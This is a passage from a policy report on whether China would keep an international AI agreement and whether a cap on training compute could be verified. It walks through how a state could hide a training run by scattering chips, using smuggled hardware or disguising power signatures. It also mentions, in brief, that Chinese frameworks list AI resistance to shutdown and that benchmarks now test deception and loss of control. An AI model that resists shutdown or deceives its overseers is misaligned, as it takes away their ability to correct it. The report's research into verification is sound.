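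Decoupling can hide a nuclear test by making the explosion look smaller. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that the best recorded result, in a salt dome, cut an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70. In rock, which is what China's test site has, the study estimated a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The network can detect explosions that small at a known test site, where it has past signals for comparison, but not reliably. The study also found that explosions of between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs, so cheating on this scale could bring a military benefit.

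China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. Donald Trump had indeed announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with others. But China has also made its denial harder to check. The State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the monitoring organisation's access to data from its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. A government might withhold such data to hide tests, or because it keeps everything about its arsenal secret.

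China has apparently set off no large nuclear explosion since 1996. It is not known whether it has set off any too small for sensors to detect reliably. Once the treaty is in force, its members will be able to demand on-site inspections, which might settle cases like this one. If the American account is right, this case is the worst precedent of the four, because the state would have ordered the breach and used engineering to conceal it.

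The two governments have at least begun to discuss access to nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported in October that they were considering visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. CNN's source said the idea came from China, while *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described the Trump administration as pushing for it.

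China can point to the American record in reply. The United States has withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. It also gave no formal answer to Russia's offer to keep observing New START's limits before that treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Openly leaving a treaty is lawful, unlike secretly violating it, but it still gives Beijing a reason to doubt how long the United States will keep its promises.

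### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It provided for no inspectors, and proving a breach required showing both who had hacked a company and why.

Intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and counted more than 60 active break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. The United States had just indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Shortly before the 2015 summit, American officials also signalled that they were preparing sanctions. The pledge may have helped keep intrusions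 low, but it can't have started the fall. FireEye also thought that the remaining attacks had become more focused, and some of the apparent drop may have been due to better concealment.

The restraint didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with running a long hacking campaign against technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges and accused the United States of large-scale hacking. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to protect.

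Of the four cases, this is probably the most similar to an AI limit without inspections. State agencies had to give up something valuable, and there was no agreed way to check that they had. China seems to have complied, at least partly, while it expected to face consequences for not complying.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Factories had used the gas to make insulating foam. China reported that it had stopped production, and the protocol's fund had paid it to close its plants.

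Scientists outside China discovered that CFC-11 production had resumed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to estimate that emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

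China's government inspected more than a thousand companies, found CFC-11 at a small number of them and promised to prosecute. It said the illegal production it had found was too small to explain the global rise. Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China had released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes below the yearly average for 2014–2017 and back to the level before the surge. Measurements of related gases suggested that production had begun to fall in 2017 or 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the surge became public.

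Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered or approved the CFC-11 production. More likely, small factories broke the rules and local officials failed to stop them. The central government had the power to act and used it after outsiders published evidence, but it had missed or tolerated several years of illegal production. Detection was also partly luck, because CFC-11 drifts across borders. AI inspectors can't count on similar luck, because a training run releases nothing so distinctive.

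### What Chinese AI companies promised

Voluntary pledges are the closest thing to a record on AI itself. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to decide which risks would be intolerable and what they would do if a model reached them. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

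In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a pledge organised by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Some of its language matches the Seoul text. In both, companies promised to test models for severe dangers by attacking them as an adversary would, and to be open about what the models can do. The Chinese pledge goes further on data security and mentions open-source models, but it lacks the core of the Seoul text, the thresholds at which a company would have to act. Singer suggests that China's government may have thought such thresholds too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to lift the economy.

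Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They described compliance elsewhere as patchy, so this is partly a failing of voluntary pledges in general. The best example of a published safety framework in China comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, rather than from a big developer. The two organizations released it in July 2025, along with the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models.

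That same month CnAISDA, the network meant to represent China among the world's AI safety institutes, reissued the December pledge with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was not listed on the new version. A reader commenting on the article by Elmgren and colleagues objected that the new text was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge. If so, DeepSeek didn't withdraw from anything. The disclosures were the companies' own accounts of what they had done.

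Chinese companies have continued to sign pledges, with thirteen making commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. These commitments are not evidence that any company has published a safety framework since the October 2025 count, though one may have. The pledges may matter more for their influence on later law. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

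### What China's AI rules enforce

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The pre-launch assessments and product removals that Tse cites show that regulators can enforce them. Chinese regulators have more direct control over developers than the US government has had over American ones, but it is unclear what they check.

Chinese safety tests mostly check content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank behind the tests and the December pledge, observed in late 2025 that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own tests showed how much content checks can miss. It examined 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, three companies that had signed the pledge a year earlier. People without expertise got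 working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7 percent of the time, according to AI Safety in China.

CAICT's tests have also narrowed and then widened again. The first version of its benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about power-seeking. By early 2025, as ChinAI noted, the published results covered only hallucination, in which models make things up. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these new categories. CAICT also usually publishes results without naming the models, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular developer has improved.

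Chinese regulators act on ordinary security problems as well as content, and they can do so quickly. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in early 2026, several agencies issued warnings or guidance within about two months, according to AI Safety in China. The agencies were concerned about leaked data, malicious plug-ins and agents that misread instructions.

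Chinese official documents discuss loss of control over AI, but there is not yet much enforcement to address it. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, lists dangers such as resistance to shutdown, but it is only guidance, and companies face no set penalty for ignoring it. TC260 has created a working group on AI safety that could turn such concerns into standards. The six priorities it announced for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails, but none of them mentions loss of control. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called the existing rules fragmented and poorly implemented, and wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development of an extremely dangerous system. Beijing could probably stop a company without such a law, but other governments would find it hard to predict when it would act, because there is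 no settled trigger for doing so.

### What the record predicts

If an AI agreement included inspections, China would probably file its declarations, admit inspectors to the declared sites and follow the rules there. Disputes would then be over undeclared sites and research that the agreement allows for one purpose but forbids for another. If outsiders caught Chinese companies cheating, the CFC-11 case suggests that Beijing would dispute the scale of the cheating and then crack down on it.

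Without inspections, China would probably still take part, but its reports might be incomplete. How much it withheld would depend on what it expected to lose if caught, as with the cyber pledge, and on its relations with the United States at the time.

These predictions rest on four main cases and a comparison with biological weapons, and the most serious allegation among them is unproven. The difference in China's record between inspected and uninspected agreements may also overstate the effect of inspections. Governments accept inspectors most readily where they have little to hide, so China's good record under the chemical weapons treaty may owe as much to its lack of interest in the weapons as to the inspections. Without inspections, a country that complies can't prove it, so accusations accumulate whether or not it has cheated.

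None of these cases tests the situation that worries Aschenbrenner most, in which China could gain a lasting lead over the United States by breaking an agreement. Chemical weapons, cheap foam and stolen trade secrets offered no such lead, and small nuclear tests would have brought only modest gains. The record is a reasonable guide to how China would treat a testing standard or an incident channel, but a much weaker guide to whether it would keep to a cap on training if its leaders believed they could gain such a lead by breaking it.

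## Whether a limit on AI computing power could be verified

China's past conduct is a weak guide to whether it would comply with a cap on training compute, so the case for a cap depends heavily on whether cheating would be detected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that treaty drafters target compute because nobody can yet define or measure dangerous AI well enough to ban it directly. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

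### The treaty MIRI's researchers propose

One of the most detailed drafts comes from MIRI, the American campaign group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft has four main limits:

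- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility.

The cap is below what Chinese developers have already done, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ operations.

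Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site to a challenge inspection, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the unanimous consent of an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, a veto that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give its members.

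The penalties start with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Beijing already objects to chip export controls as coercion, and both Beijing and Washington would find these terms hard to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree.

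*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that named a cap, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ operations, the strictest, to 10²⁷. American politicians usually object to calls for a pause on the grounds that China might not pause too. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about a pause, he said he didn't know, and asked "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

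### What each country would gain

If the treaty held, it would protect both countries from losing control of a superintelligence and from the other building one first. The other gains and losses would be uneven. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States but regain access to American chips, because chip sales between members would be approved by default under the draft. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous consent, so the United States could still block them.

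Dodge and Hochberg are right that a country slightly behind gains more from a freeze, and American leaders would want strong evidence that China wasn't cheating.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. No international system does this yet, though manufacturers keep sales records and the United States licenses many exports. China's own chip industry is growing, and tracking its chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

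Records of older chips have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their corporate owners. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

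A register of data centres would make hiding one a breach in itself, although the register alone would not reveal a hidden site. Once China had declared its clusters, the United States would only need to find an undeclared one to show a violation, and would not have to prove what the chips had been computing.

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without China's permission, and they work well for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, and a site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

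Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters and paper mills. In China, the records would also have to come from Chinese utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government were actively hiding it. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

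On-site inspection could settle many of these doubts, though no international inspectorate for AI exists. An inspector inside a large data centre could easily tell it from a warehouse. But inspectors have to know where to look, and 20 visits a year would not be enough to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors at a declared data centre would still have to tell whether its chips were running existing models, which MIRI's treaty allows, or training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features that log a chip's activity, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle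 they identified, but judged that a state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers had developed them much further. Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms inside chips to take two to five years. Until then, they propose relying on on-site inspectors and switching off any chips the inspectors cannot verify.

The most visible progress has been in power sensors. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, which produces a regular pulse in the site's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a full day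 the meter still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

No one has yet shown that this works in a real data centre. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off. At the full-day test's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a thousand honest sites checked daily would produce about one false alarm a day. Work on real hardware has begun, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. None of these methods helps at a site that inspectors haven't found.

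Governments can already use spies and whistleblowers to learn where a hidden site is and what it does. A secret project needs builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if a group of them disappeared from public work. Their draft also offers asylum to informants. But Baker and colleagues point out that relying on informants works only if enough people know about the project and some are willing to report it. A Chinese military project could choose its staff for loyalty, and an informant there would run a grave risk.

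### A hidden training run in numbers

Suppose a government wanted to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's cap. An H100 chip running at about 40 percent of its maximum speed performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5×10¹⁹ a day. Finishing the run in 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts.

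A satellite would probably spot a single building of that size if nobody had disguised it. Sales records alone would not rule the run out, since 29,000 chips are only about 3 percent of the million that investigators might fail to trace. Changing the assumptions makes a large difference:

| Case | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Better algorithms need a third of the operations | 9,600 | 14 MW |
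| Better algorithms need a ninth of the operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| New chips work four times as fast and use twice the power | 7,200 | 20 MW |
| Ten sites, with no loss of efficiency | 2,900 at each | 4 MW at each |
| Ten sites, with half the work wasted | 5,800 at each | 8 MW at each |
| A run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 MW |

Over time, improvements in algorithms matter most. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a secret project could match the starting case with less than 10 megawatts after about 15 months. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which is harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods and screening what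 researchers ask AI models to do, but notes that users could disguise their requests.

Scattering the chips would be a quicker way to evade satellites, though somewhat less efficient. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training runs spread over sites too small to appear on MIRI's register. Exceeding MIRI's cap this way was feasible and fairly cheap, but the cost rose steeply for the largest runs. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommends stricter registration rules, chip tracking and forensic accounting. The most pessimistic view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade.

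Under MIRI's design, a low cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but a training run just above it needs only a few hundred chips, too few to find by satellite. A cap near 10²⁶ operations would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models.

### When cheating pays

A country has an incentive to cheat when its expected gain, (1−p)G, exceeds its expected loss, pL, where p is the probability that the other side catches the cheating in time, G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. Deterrence therefore requires p to be greater than G/(G+L). If the gain is twice the loss, for example, p must exceed two thirds.

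The longer a secret project lasts, the more likely it is to be detected. If investigators had a 10 percent chance of finding a project each month, they would catch about 72 percent of year-long projects but only about 30 percent of 100-day training runs. The months a government spends gathering chips and preparing a site therefore matter as much for detection as the run itself. Combining methods also improves the odds, and three independent methods, each with a 40 percent chance of success, would together catch 78 percent of violations. In practice, the methods are not fully independent, because a small site can escape both satellites and electricity checks.

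If leaders in either country believe, as Aschenbrenner does, that a small lead would be decisive, G could be much larger. With G at 100 and L still at 5, p must exceed 95 percent, which no existing verification system could guarantee. Raising L to 50 would bring the requirement back to two thirds, which helps explain why MIRI's penalties are so severe. If leaders instead believed that nobody could control the winning system, G would be close to zero or negative, and modest verification would be enough. Each government's beliefs about superintelligence may therefore matter more than the quality of the sensors.

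Cheating would probably be harder to detect in China than in the United States, so the United States would need more intrusive inspections than China would to be equally confident of compliance. Epoch AI finds data centres partly through permits and company documents, and counts of large data centres probably miss some Chinese ones. American companies also face a free press and independent courts. On the other hand, they own far more chips, and a secret project could hide 29,000 among them.

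### Do export controls help?

American controls on chip exports could make a cap easier to negotiate. Washington could offer to relax them, as MIRI's draft in effect does by presuming approval for sales to members. The controls also leave fewer advanced chips in China to count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that the methods used to enforce them could later serve a treaty. One such method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server, which limits how far the chip can be from that server.

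But export controls also encourage smuggling, which hides chips from regulators. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even the low estimate is more than three times the number needed for the training run in the example. The owners of these chips have a strong incentive to keep them off any register, and a government that wanted to cheat could start with them. Controls also encourage China to build its own chips, which would make sales records less useful and the threat to cut off supply less effective.

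The tightening of US export controls in November 2026 shows both effects. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres abroad that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that it took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

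The rule may make Chinese computing harder to monitor, even if it slows Chinese AI. When a Chinese company rents chips from a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, American officials can question the data centre's operator. They lose that source of information if the company turns to smuggled or Chinese-made chips at home. Oversight has been imperfect even abroad. In 2024, the US Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into suspected diversion of chips to China.

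The export controls are therefore most useful to a treaty if the United States is willing to relax them in exchange for inspections while China still needs American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest replacing some country-wide bans with verified limits on how buyers use chips. If the United States treats the controls as permanent, China gains little by opening its data centres, and smuggling and domestic production will keep adding to the chips that inspectors would have to find.

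### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks and finally by attacking its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each government from attempting such a project.

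A credible threat of sabotage raises L in the incentive condition and also lowers G, because an attack can stop a project before it produces any benefit. It also doesn't require China to sign an agreement. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that the threat works only if each side can see what the other is building. Small or scattered sites would weaken deterrence just as they weaken a treaty, and a government acting on poor intelligence might attack a harmless data centre.

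*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection, that advanced AI may strengthen cyber defences and surveillance until covert sabotage no longer works. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack on a nuclear power's territory. That country's leaders might not believe the threat, and carrying it out could be disastrous. It's also unclear how much AI progress would justify an attack, because there is no agreed threshold.

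Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to the charge of warmongering by saying that they are not urging anyone to attack. They argue that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so it is better to manage the danger openly, as the nuclear powers learned to do. This answers the moral complaint better than the practical ones. With a registered cap and inspections, each side would know what it could build without provoking an attack, and could check a suspicion before acting. MIRI's draft already combines a cap with MAIM's approach, since its final penalty is the same kind of attack.
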